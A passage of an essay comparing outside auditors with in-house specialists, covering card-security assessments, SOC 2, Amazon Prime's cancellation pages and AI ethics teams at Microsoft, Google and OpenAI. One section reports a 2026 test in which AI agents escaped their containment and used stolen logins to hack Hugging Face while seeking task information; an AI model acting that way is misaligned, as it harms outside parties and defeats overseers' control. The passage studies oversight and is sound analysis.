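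Carr's better complaint was that the hundred or so accredited firms could have warned each other about the thieves' method, which had been used many times in the months before the Heartland robbery. Outside specialists are attractive partly because they see many companies and can carry lessons between them. Carr suspected that client confidentiality and competition between the firms hindered this. Heartland later helped set up a group in which processors share details of attacks under a nondisclosure agreement, and companies handling about 85% of the processing industry's transactions joined. An AI company hiring an outside auditor might reasonably ask whether the auditor is free to use what it has learned from previous clients.

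### Target, Savvis and the lawsuits

Similarly, Trustwave told the retailer Target in September 2013 that it met the card standard, and a breach began about two months later. Malware exposed the card details of 40 million customers and the personal information of 70 million, according to *Target Data Breach Derivative Suit Dismissed* (Breaux and Newman, 2016). More than 100 lawsuits followed.

One of them was unusual because it named the assessor as a defendant as well as the retailer. Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank, which had issued some of the stolen cards, sued Target and Trustwave in Chicago on 24 March 2014. They alleged that Trustwave had told Target there were no vulnerabilities in its systems. That would go much further than a finding of compliance, and no honest assessor could say it. The banks also said that Trustwave was supposed to be watching for intrusions during the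 theft, which lasted nearly three weeks. Trustwave's chief executive replied that his firm "did not monitor Target's network", as Advisen's *Banks withdraw suit against Trustwave, Target* reports.

Both banks withdrew within a week or so. They gave no reason, according to Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave*. They kept the right to sue again, but their withdrawal meant that no court examined whether Trustwave had done its work badly. The withdrawal may have vindicated Trustwave, but banks can drop a case for many reasons.

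Merrick Bank had a stronger claim against Savvis, which had assessed the processor CardSystems under Visa's older programme. Visa would not accept transactions from CardSystems without a compliance report, so CardSystems hired Savvis to produce one. According to The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, Merrick agreed terms for a deal involving CardSystems in April 2004 but waited for the certification. Savvis delivered a favourable report in June, and Merrick signed in July. In May 2005 CardSystems told Merrick it had suffered a breach.

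The breach exposed up to 40 million card records. Merrick said it had to pay the card networks about $16 million, which went to the banks that had issued the cards, according to InfoLawGroup's *Merrick Bank v. Savvis* (2009). Merrick accused Savvis of negligence and negligent misrepresentation. It said CardSystems had poor firewalls, kept data it should have deleted and failed to encrypt it, and that these were "obvious failures" to meet Visa's rules. American Banker's *Merrick Suit Against Savvis Advances* reported that the suit could go ahead, but no court had yet decided whether Savvis was to blame.

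The legal difficulty is that Savvis had a contract with CardSystems, not with Merrick. A lawyer quoted by The Green Sheet doubted whether an auditor owes a duty of care to anyone except its client. The client may not be able to sue either. Carr told SC Media that Heartland's contract with Trustwave prohibited Heartland from suing. An assessor could therefore pay no damages for a careless certificate, however many people relied on it.

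An assessor can still lose business, as Trustwave did when Heartland replaced it with VeriSign. The council also grades assessors' work and puts weak firms on probation, giving them 30 to 180 days to improve before they risk removal from its list. SC Media counted at least four firms that had been put on probation. These measures give assessors some reason to be rigorous, but a firm that loses clients by being strict loses revenue every year, while a lenient firm may go a decade before one of its clients suffers a breach.

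### "They weren't compliant on the day"

The card industry's standard reply to this is that the breached companies had stopped complying by the time of the breach. *An open letter to Heartland CEO Robert Carr* (Dissent, 2009) reproduces a version of this reply by the security analyst Rich Mogull. He wrote that an auditor can inspect a bank one day and somebody can leave the vault unlocked the next, and that Heartland's own security staff were responsible for knowing the difference between passing a check and being safe.

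Mogull's general point is right, and the best figures support it. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) collects interim assessments, which companies commission some months before the official yearly one. Nearly all the companies had passed a previous assessment. The share with every required item still in place was:

| Year | Fully compliant at the interim check |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% |
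| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |
| 2021 | 38.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% |
| 2023 | 14.3% |

Despite the sharp fall in 2023, the average company was missing only 4.5% of the items, fewer than in most earlier years. The sample is also small. Verizon's totals are consistent with about 65 assessments in 2023 and 35 in 2022, each covering 448 items, and the assessments come from six firms, including Verizon. Verizon attributes the fall partly to the work of preparing for a new version of the standard.

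Full compliance is also an extremely demanding test. Suppose a company keeps each of 448 items in place 99% of the time, and suppose the lapses are independent. The chance that everything is in place on a given day is

0.99^448 ≈ 1.1%

Real companies do better than this because lapses cluster in badly run ones. Still, with this many items, an investigator will nearly always find something missing after a breach, whether or not it contributed to the theft.

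This makes the industry's reply much weaker than it sounds. If the standard gave no protection, thieves chose their victims at random, and 14% of companies were fully compliant at any time, 86 out of every 100 victims would still be non-compliant. A long record with no compliant victims would be stronger evidence that the standard works, since 20 random breaches in a row would all miss compliant companies only about 5% of the time. But investigators search a breached company far harder than an assessor searches a paying client, and they know roughly where to look, so they are more likely to find non-compliance.

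The reply also fits Heartland badly. The flaw had been in the web form for years, through several certifications, so it could not be blamed on a lapse since the last audit. Either it lay outside the scope of the assessments or the assessors missed it. Mogull could still fairly say that Heartland should have known what a certificate was worth.

So the reply may successfully defend the standard, but only by giving up most of what people want from the certificate. A bank deciding whether to trust a processor wants to know about the next twelve months. A recent certificate probably shows that most of the controls are in place, which is useful, but it is poor evidence that all of them are, and a thief may need only one gap. The PCI Security Standards Council seems to accept this. In its *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*, its technology chief says companies should never treat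 compliance as the end goal.

The regime probably reduces theft, since encrypting card numbers and fixing known flaws are plainly good ideas, but there is no sound causal evidence of how much. Violino (2015) reports Verizon's finding that breached companies tend to have below-average compliance. In Verizon's 2018 figures, as eWeek reported, only 8.4% of companies with a confirmed card breach had met the requirement to track and monitor access, compared with 60.3% of companies in the 2023 interim checks. That is a big difference, even allowing for the gap in years and the harsher scrutiny after a breach. But a company that neglects its logs probably neglects other things too, so the figures can't show how much the logs themselves help, let alone how much the outside assessor adds.

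The card networks could estimate what a full assessment achieves by comparing breach rates among merchants just above and just below the transaction threshold that triggers one. A merchant with 6.1 million transactions a year should be much like one with 5.9 million, except that the first needs a full assessment and the second can fill in a questionnaire. The networks could also compare large merchants that use outside assessors with those that use their own staff, though these groups may differ in other ways. The networks and the merchants' banks are well placed to gather the data.

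### SOC 2 and the Delve allegations

Technology companies face a looser version of the same system. A business that stores other companies' data often shows customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the business's controls over security and, if the business chooses, over matters such as privacy. A "Type I" report describes the controls on one date, while a "Type II" report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months, which partly fixes the snapshot problem. Customers rely on these reports when choosing suppliers.

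Unlike the card standard, SOC 2 has no fixed list of technical items. The company describes its own controls, and the accountant judges whether they meet broad criteria. This suits a wide range of businesses but makes it harder for a customer to spot a superficial examination. Start-ups that need a report to win their first big customer want it quickly, and vendors now sell software that gathers the evidence and drafts the paperwork.

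In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, one of these software companies, of producing fake evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for firms that then rubber-stamped them (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). Development Corporate repeats a claim that the same boilerplate, including its grammatical mistakes, appeared in 99.8% of 494 reports. IANS warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that companies that relied on flawed certificates could face the legal consequences themselves.

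Delve denies this, saying that it supplies a platform and templates, while independent, accredited auditors reach their own conclusions and issue the reports. Privaxi's *"SOC 2 in Two Weeks" Sounded Great*, a post by a compliance vendor, calls the dispute unresolved, so this should not be treated as a proven case of rubber-stamping. The shared wording is weaker evidence than it first appears, because auditors everywhere use standard phrases. Proof that the conclusions existed before the auditor had looked at any evidence would be much more damaging.

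The incentives are worrying even if Delve did nothing wrong. A software company that promises fast reports has a reason to refer customers to lenient auditors, which encourages auditors who depend on those referrals to be lenient. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* cites an April 2026 warning from the Journal of Accountancy that such business ties can threaten an auditor's independence through undue influence and self-interest. KPMG sells audits itself and would presumably benefit if cheaper rivals lost business, but the concern is sound. In this arrangement the client leaves even the choice of auditor to the software company, which may have a stronger interest in a quick pass than the client does.

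### Why card security was a good candidate for auditing

Despite its faults, the card regime had advantages that AI companies may lack. The first is a written standard. Two competent assessors who look at the same server should usually agree on whether it encrypts card numbers. They would find it much harder to agree on whether an email assistant treats people fairly, because they would first have to decide what fairness requires. The networks also keep their rules current, and Verizon counts 11 updates since the standard began.

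Card security also has a known adversary. Thieves want card numbers to sell or spend, so an assessor can start from the numbers and work out how someone might reach them. Thieves also reuse methods that work, which is why Carr thought a warning could have saved Heartland. Much of the harm in AI ethics, however, has no adversary. The assistant works worse for people writing in their second language because the training data contained less of their kind of writing, or because no one on the team thought to check.

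Finally, banks can add up the charges that customers dispute after their cards are stolen, and bill somebody for the losses, as Merrick found when it had to pay $16 million. The networks therefore have a financial reason to want the checks to work, and they can cut off companies that fail them. A certificate for AI agents that spend money could borrow a lot from the card industry, because if the email assistant pays a fraudster, the loss will appear on a bank statement in much the same way. But no bank will bill anyone if the assistant gives a second-language writer slightly worse answers for a year, and she may never find out herself.

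## Interface designers in product teams and the Amazon Prime case

Interface design has no equivalent of the card industry's yearly certificate. Designers decide what appears on each screen and what happens when someone presses a button. They usually work inside product teams, and people who want companies to embed ethics specialists often hope to copy this arrangement. It works well for most design decisions, but it failed for years at Amazon, where confusing screens brought in money.

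### Four ways to organise designers

Many companies first hire an outside design agency, then often copy its structure when they employ their own designers. Merholz and Skinner, who both worked at an agency, describe this in *The Centralized Partnership*, a chapter of their O'Reilly book on design organisations. A product manager sends a written brief to a central studio, and the studio's director picks designers from a pool, to which they return when they finish. Some studios charge for their designers' time, and the product manager may prefer to hire an outside agency.

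A central studio keeps the company's products consistent and gives designers colleagues to learn from. But its designers usually arrive after the product team has made the important decisions. If they find a problem while watching people use the product, the team may have no time left to fix it. One former client of Merholz and Skinner described the designers' role as "Shut Up and Color". People make much the same complaint about outside auditors, but these designers are employees, so hiring specialists in-house isn't enough to get them involved early.

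The usual remedy is to embed one or two designers in each product team, alongside the engineers and a product manager, who decides what the team should build. The designers take part from the start and share responsibility for the result, which makes them harder to ignore. Over time, though, they can become lonely and stale, with few colleagues who understand their craft. Teams also duplicate each other's work. If two teams build different photo galleries, for example, customers have to learn both.

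Embedded designers can also find it hard to resist a product manager. The company may have a head of design at headquarters, but each product team does its own hiring, and the head of design mostly gives advice. A designer who thinks a page misleads customers may therefore have no senior ally with the authority to change it.

Merholz and Skinner prefer a mixed form. Designers work in groups of two to seven, each attached to one part of the business, but all report to a single design head, much as Microsoft's deputy security chiefs report to its head of security.

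The evidence for any of these structures is thin. Merholz and Skinner rely on their own experience, as does the newsletter *The Design Manager's Field Guide*, which found the drawbacks of the mixed form minor compared with those of embedding. McKinsey's *Redesigning the design department* surveyed companies and found that no single structure was better than the others at integrating designers, but that the most successful teams shared incentives across different kinds of staff. If that is right, a team's incentives to follow a designer's advice may matter more than the designer's place in the company's structure.

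### Why design suits embedding

Design consists largely of small decisions, such as what a button says or which box comes first. A team may make dozens of them in a week, and it can't send each one to an outside studio and wait for an answer. A designer on the team also knows why the engineers rejected the obvious solution last month. The team can settle many disagreements by showing two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of customers and comparing what they do.

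Most importantly, bad design usually costs the team money. Suppose 1,000 people a day try to buy something, and a confusing delivery page makes 50 of them give up. The team loses those sales and can see the loss almost immediately. A designer who fixes the page improves the figure managers use to judge the whole team, so suggesting the fix doesn't take much courage.

### Six clicks to leave Prime

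Amazon Prime members get faster delivery, films and other benefits for $14.99 a month or $139 a year. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, sued Amazon over how people joined and left the service. The FTC accused Amazon of using "dark patterns", designs that trick or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make.

The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) includes pictures of the checkout pages. In one version, a shopper paying for something else saw a large orange button marked "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Pressing it started a free trial of Prime, which turned into a paid subscription unless the shopper cancelled. To refuse, the shopper had to find a small blue link that said they did not want fast, free shipping.

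Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. It introduced the process in 2016 and kept it largely unchanged in the United States until about April 2023. On a computer, the customer first had to find the Prime membership page, the eleventh item in the third column of a menu. The process then ran as follows:

| Page | What it showed | How to keep going |
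|---|---|---|
| Membership page | Details of the subscription | "Manage Membership", then "End Membership", the last of three choices |
| First Iliad page | The benefits the customer had used, with links to deals, videos and music | "Continue to Cancel", between "Remind Me Later" and "Keep My Benefits" |
| Second Iliad page | Other payment plans and discounts, with a warning about losing special offers | "Continue to Cancel" again |
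| Third Iliad page | Buttons to get a reminder, stay, pause, or end the membership on a later date | "End Now", the last of five buttons |

Joining Prime took one or two clicks, while leaving took at least six, or eight on a phone. The FTC stresses that only the last button cancelled the membership immediately, which is a little harsh because the button above it also stopped future charges, though without a refund for the current period. But many of the other links took customers out of the process without cancelling, and in 2020 a group of Amazon staff told management that some people left the process early because they thought they had already cancelled.

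### How much a screen can change a choice

Cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad, according to internal documents leaked to the news site Insider and cited in Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*. That figure is hard to interpret because other things may have changed at the same time, and some customers may have been glad to learn of a cheaper plan. It would help to know what share of the people who started to cancel stayed and then used no Prime services for the next 30 days. The FTC's complaint includes that figure, but it is blacked out in the public version.

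In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered close to 2,000 American adults a fictitious identity-protection plan with a monthly fee, and randomly varied the screens they saw. When people could simply accept or decline, 11.3% accepted. Acceptance rose to 25.8% with a mildly manipulative version, which labelled acceptance as "recommended" and made people click through more screens to refuse. It reached 41.9% with an aggressive version, which added pages that people had to wait through and a confusingly worded question.

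Because the groups were random, the 11.3% is a fair estimate of how many people in each group would have taken the plan if asked plainly. So in the mild group, the screens themselves account for

(25.8 − 11.3) ÷ 25.8 ≈ 56%

of the acceptances. The aggressive version made many people angry, but the mild one mostly did not. A company that uses mild manipulation may therefore gain customers without receiving the complaints that would normally warn its designers of a problem.

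### What Amazon's staff warned

Amazon had, in effect, both an embedded team and a central in-house team. Some designers and researchers worked inside the Prime department, and a separate design department studied customer complaints across the company. The FTC alleges that staff in both had known since at least 2016 that the sign-up pages tricked people, and that they urged management to change them. Amazon called the FTC's claims false. The FTC also chose which internal documents to quote, though the quotations are still stronger evidence than its own descriptions.

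In 2018 researchers tested clearer pages on a small group of American shoppers. The sign-up button offered a 30-day free trial instead of free shipping, the link to refuse said only "No Thanks", and the price appeared outside the small print. Sign-ups fell, and executives from the Prime and design departments met to discuss how many sign-ups Amazon would give up to prevent accidental ones. Amazon judged the Prime department largely by its number of subscribers and the design department partly by how many customer "frustrations" it removed. Each side argued for its own measure, but only the Prime department could change Prime's pages, and it dropped the project.

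In 2019 the design department appealed to Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice-president with authority over both departments. He read a memo explaining that customers "sign up without knowing they did". According to the FTC, he told the Prime department to improve the pages only "while not hurting signups". Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions* reports that the case against Grandinetti was dismissed.

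In 2020 Prime's own staff tried again. One employee wrote to Jamil Ghani, a Prime vice-president, that an unknown $12.99 charge could be a family's grocery money. Others pointed out that every test compared a new page with the existing misleading one, so a more honest page always looked like a failure. They proposed considering customers' trust as well. Neil Lindsay, the senior vice-president who ran Prime, agreed to back them. That September Amazon introduced a proper "No thanks" button, showed the price clearly and relabelled the sign-up button.

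Subscriptions fell, and by November Prime was on course to miss its financial goals. In December Lindsay and Ghani restored the old pages. Two weeks later a group led by a researcher from the design department asked Ghani and a design executive to "urgently revisit" the decision, without success.

Managers also pressed staff to soften their warnings. When a program manager raised a similar concern in an email to many colleagues, a vice-president replied that it was "not appropriate to have this conversation over email". Later, staff wrote in a draft memo that the design department had studied mistaken sign-ups since 2016 and told Prime's leaders about them. Ghani had them revise it because it "reads accusatory".

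Even so, the staff had a high detection rate and, despite that pressure, a fairly high reporting rate. They found the fault and told executives who had the power to fix it, but the executives chose not to. An outside auditor who reported privately to the same executives would only have told them what they already knew. Amazon began to give way after the FTC formally demanded information in March 2021, while European regulators were also applying pressure. The staff's warnings then supplied much of the FTC's evidence. Unfortunately, other companies might respond to this case by telling their specialists to write less down.

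### The settlement

The trial began on 22 September 2025, and the parties settled on its fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). The judge had already ruled that Amazon broke the law by collecting customers' billing details before telling them all the important terms. He had made no such finding about cancellation, and because of the settlement, no jury would decide whether Iliad was unlawful. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that Amazon and its executives admitted no guilt, and that the company said it worked hard to make joining and leaving simple.

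Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and set aside $1.5 billion for refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted sign-ups or obstacles to cancelling had affected 35 million people. Amazon must obey the order for ten years. Lindsay and Ghani paid nothing but must obey it for three years.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) is unusually specific about design. Amazon must offer a clear way to decline Prime, mention Prime membership on the sign-up button, and show the price and automatic renewal on the same page. It must also let people cancel through the medium they used to join, without making the process difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming. Axios' *How to get a refund from the Amazon Prime FTC settlement* (2025) reports that Amazon said it had already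 made the changes.

The order also created an outside supervisor, with better safeguards than a card assessor has. The FTC nominates the supervisor and the court approves the choice, so Amazon pays for the check without choosing who does it. Amazon must also hand over whatever the supervisor needs. But the supervisor checks only the refunds. To check the pages, the FTC relies on a sworn report from Amazon after one year, the copies Amazon must keep of every screen, and its own right to demand documents, interview willing staff or pose as a customer.

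Refunds have used up the money slowly. The FTC says that Amazon had paid over $845 million by September 2026, when the agency announced additional payments (FTC, 2026). A revised order raised the maximum refund per customer from $51 to $200, and payments will continue until April 2027.

Amazon may have profited from the misleading pages even after the settlement. Prime fees brought in about $25 billion a year when the FTC sued, so $2.5 billion is about five weeks' worth. The refunds cover people who joined or tried to leave during a six-year period. If fees had been $25 billion in each of those years, the settlement would be 1.7% of the $150 billion total. On that rough assumption, Amazon profited if more than about one dollar in 60 came from people who didn't want to be members. This estimate leaves out legal costs and lost trust, which would reduce Amazon's gain, and the extra shopping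 that members do, which would increase it.

### When the harm brings in money

Some companies have applied the design model directly to ethics, as Microsoft did with its Ethics and Society team, which grew out of design. Amazon's experience suggests that this will work best where the harm is also a loss for the product team.

If the email assistant misunderstands customers who write in a second language, some of them will stop using it. A specialist who proposes a fix is helping the team reach its own goal, although the team may not notice the loss if these customers are few. But if the assistant asks for permission before every payment, some customers will change their minds, so a version that pays without asking will complete more purchases. If managers judge the team by completed purchases, the riskier version will do better in the team's quick tests, just as the confusing button did in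 Amazon's.

The assistant also reads messages from people who never agreed to let an AI system process them. They have no subscription to cancel, so their objections won't appear in the team's sales figures. An embedded specialist can speak up for them, but has only moral arguments to use against a sales target.

Losses must also arrive soon enough to matter. Microsoft's old signing key did the company no harm until hackers used it. Amazon may have lost a good deal of trust in the long run because of its misleading pages, as its own staff feared. That loss would be spread across the whole company and many years, while the lost sign-ups showed up in Prime's results within about two months.

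The Amazon Prime case suggests that in-house specialists, whether central or embedded, need outside help when their advice would cost the company money, and that the outsider needs some power to publish findings or impose penalties. It doesn't show that central teams work better than embedded ones, since Amazon's separate design department also failed to persuade the company.

### Would better metrics or a design head help?

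Amazon tried mild versions of two remedies that defenders of in-house work could propose, better measures of success and more power for designers, and both failed. The design department had its own measure of success but no authority over Prime. Grandinetti had authority over both departments and, on the FTC's account, favoured sign-ups. When the Prime department's staff persuaded Lindsay to give weight to trust, the new pages lasted about three months.

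A stronger remedy would be a design head who could block a page. Merholz and Skinner want design leaders to push back on unreasonable demands, which would be a start. But they recommend a single design head mainly to keep products consistent and support designers' careers, and they don't show that one would protect customers from the company. A design head normally answers to the same chief executive as the head of sales, and will probably lose a dispute with sales if that executive cares most about growth.

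Changing the product team's target seems more promising. Suppose 1,000 shoppers see the old page and 100 join, 20 of them by accident. A clearer page prevents all 20 accidental sign-ups and puts off nobody else. If managers count all sign-ups, the clearer page scores 20% lower, with 80 instead of 100. If they count only people who meant to join, both pages score 80, and the team has no reason to oppose the change.

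Amazon could have come close to measuring this. In September 2020, the month it introduced the clearer pages, it estimated how many Prime subscribers did not know they had subscribed. It still went back to the old pages in December, because it counted those subscribers toward its financial goals like any others.

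## AI ethics and safety teams inside Microsoft, Google and OpenAI

Unlike Amazon's staff, who could test a page and count the sign-ups, specialists in AI ethics and safety often have to warn about harm that nobody has measured, in products that other people control. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each set up a prominent team for this work. Microsoft and OpenAI later closed theirs, and Google parted with both leaders of its team.

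### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft divided the work among three groups. The Office of Responsible AI wrote rules and principles for the whole company. Aether, a committee of researchers, engineers and other staff, advised senior leaders on difficult questions. The Ethics and Society team helped product groups apply the principles. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, this team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers.

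A former employee told Platformer that people would read the Office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team showed them how to apply the principles and wrote rules where there were none. It also created Judgment Call, a role-playing game that helps designers imagine the harm a product could do. A group working on the email assistant might play a customer who has just paid a fraudster, or a stranger whose message the assistant read without her consent.

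In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told its members that Microsoft's top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. One member asked him to reconsider. He refused, but said the team was not going away and was "evolving" towards "putting more of the energy within the individual product teams". Most members moved elsewhere in Microsoft. On 6 March 2023, while Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people, Montgomery told the rest that the company was closing their team.

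Montgomery's explanation in October resembled the argument for embedding ethicists in product teams. Embedding them could have been a good reform if they had kept the time and authority to work on ethics. But the reason he gave was speed, and a company can describe the same reorganisation as embedding its specialists or disbanding them. A useful test is whether the specialists' new managers judge them on their ethics work or on how soon the product ships.

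In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI model to make pictures from written descriptions. An artist's name and a medium, such as painting, were enough to produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft may have made other changes.

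The team seems to have been right about the first safeguard. About a year after the launch, OpenAI designed its next image model, DALL-E 3, to refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist, and Microsoft adopted that model for Bing. The memo may not have influenced OpenAI's decision, but an in-house team had found the problem and proposed a workable fix long before customers got one.

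In 2023 Microsoft closed the group that specialised in turning AI ethics rules into designs, just as it was adding OpenAI's models to many of its products. It kept the Office of Responsible AI and continued its other work on AI ethics. Natasha Crampton, who led the Office, wrote in May 2023 that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. A year later Microsoft put the total at about 400, more than half of them full time.

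### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Google's Ethical AI team mainly did research. Margaret Mitchell founded it and led it with Timnit Gebru. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They warned that these models use a lot of energy, pick up prejudice from the text they are trained on, and produce such fluent text that readers think the models understand it.

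Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru and Platformer both say Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work by others.

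In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too. It said she had broken its security rules by moving confidential files out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Several other senior people then left.

Gebru had earlier co-written Gender Shades, the study that led three companies to improve their face-analysis software. She was working for Microsoft when it appeared, and Microsoft was one of the companies it criticised. So employers sometimes let their staff publish embarrassing findings. But staff need permission for each paper, and outsiders rarely learn about refusals. If a company's ethics team publishes ten critical papers, readers usually can't tell whether managers blocked another five. If managers did, readers will probably trust the company more than they should.

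### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than humans. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem, because the team needed to train and test large models in its experiments.

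The promise was less generous than it sounded because it referred to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's supply doubled every year, even a team that received 20% of the 2023 amount each year would have only 10% of the total in the second year, 5% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, relying on unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never provided the promised share. OpenAI said that spreading its members more widely would help it achieve its safety goals, much the same explanation Montgomery had given at Microsoft.

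An outside auditor could have checked this promise by using OpenAI's records to add up the computing power each team had used. This would not have required any expertise in controlling superintelligent machines.

That October OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. Miles Brundage, who led that work and later helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, left because he wanted to publish more freely.

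### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident that summer. During a test, a group of the company's AI agents had escaped the environment meant to contain them and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

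OpenAI said of the three safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct by the three but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

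Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was still developing its policies while it went on. Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time.

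Wang says OpenAI objected to her having access to an executive's email. The company had given her this access for recruiting, and she says she asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they did not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and checked with his managers throughout. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. The three deny giving The Information, a technology news site, the material for an article about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor.

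The two accounts of Korbak's dismissal could refer to the same messages. OpenAI says he mishandled sensitive information, and he says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR. They disagree about whether OpenAI's rules at the time allowed him to send the messages, and outsiders can't judge that without seeing both the rules and the messages. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish them, since details of a break-in can help other attackers, and employers often say little about individual staff. But one of the committees that received the letter could review the evidence in private and publish a conclusion.

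Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, the dismissals could weaken outside checks. An evaluator needs employees who will explain which records exist and which results look odd. If those employees think a frank conversation could get them fired, the evaluator will detect fewer problems, even with the same contractual access as before. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. That would be sensible whichever account is right, because clear rules protect both confidential information and the people who handle it. Korbak and colleagues also ask the company to keep its September promise of employee-like access for outside evaluators, and fear that it will use their dismissal to justify restricting METR.

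### What ethics workers told interviewers

These three histories involve famous companies and public disputes. Two interview studies give a better idea of ordinary working life, although they date from 2022 and 2023 and mostly cover ethics staff rather than people who test the most capable models.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused, often citing confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed generally found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but described three common obstacles.

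Launch dates were one obstacle. Teams often asked for advice after they had trained a model, when there was little time to change it. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said colleagues would tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Ethics workers who had joined a project while people were still discussing the idea reported better experiences.

Companies also judged product teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics workers had to make their case in similar terms. James, a doctoral student, had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose his company more money than restraining it, but he never saw any during his internship. When ethics workers gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers reasonably asked what score to aim for, such as 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer.

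Frequent reorganisations also hurt ethics work, because ethics workers had little formal authority and relied on personal relationships. James had three bosses in three months. After each reorganisation, an ethics worker may have to build a new relationship with a product manager who is weeks away from a launch.

Some product managers didn't know these specialists existed. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of an AI ethics team at their own company. Six people are too few to estimate how common this is, but product managers who have never heard of the ethics team are unlikely to ask it for help.

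*Minimum Viable Ethics* is based on interviews conducted between February and July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. Half worked at social media companies and half at companies that sell to businesses. The interviewees had much more control over measuring a problem than over getting it fixed. A scientist brought in to help with a major launch learned that there were three months left and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think".

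Being an employee didn't guarantee good access either. One participant's product teams gave ethics staff no way to test the version that customers used, which left the staff with less access than an outside auditor with a decent contract would have had. The staff had to write programs to collect the product's answers from outside.

Ethics staff were most successful when they could point to a legal risk, a flaw that made the product worse, or a public scandal. One participant said a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any number of unhappy executives. But a manager on an ethics team said that when fairness would harm the product's results and the law did not require it, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Amazon's staff had much the same experience with the Prime pages until the FTC demanded information.

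Both studies rely on what people remember and choose to tell. Unhappy staff may be keener to talk, while confidentiality agreements may silence those with the worst stories. The studies are good evidence of what hinders ethics teams' work, but they can't show how much difference the teams made, because neither compared the products of companies with and without such teams.

These cases also don't show that outsiders would do better. Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that clients did not implement. One such recommendation is enough to put an auditor in this group, so the figure doesn't mean that clients ignored 80% of recommendations. But hiring an outsider doesn't solve the problem of managers who decline to act.

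### How a small team creates false assurance

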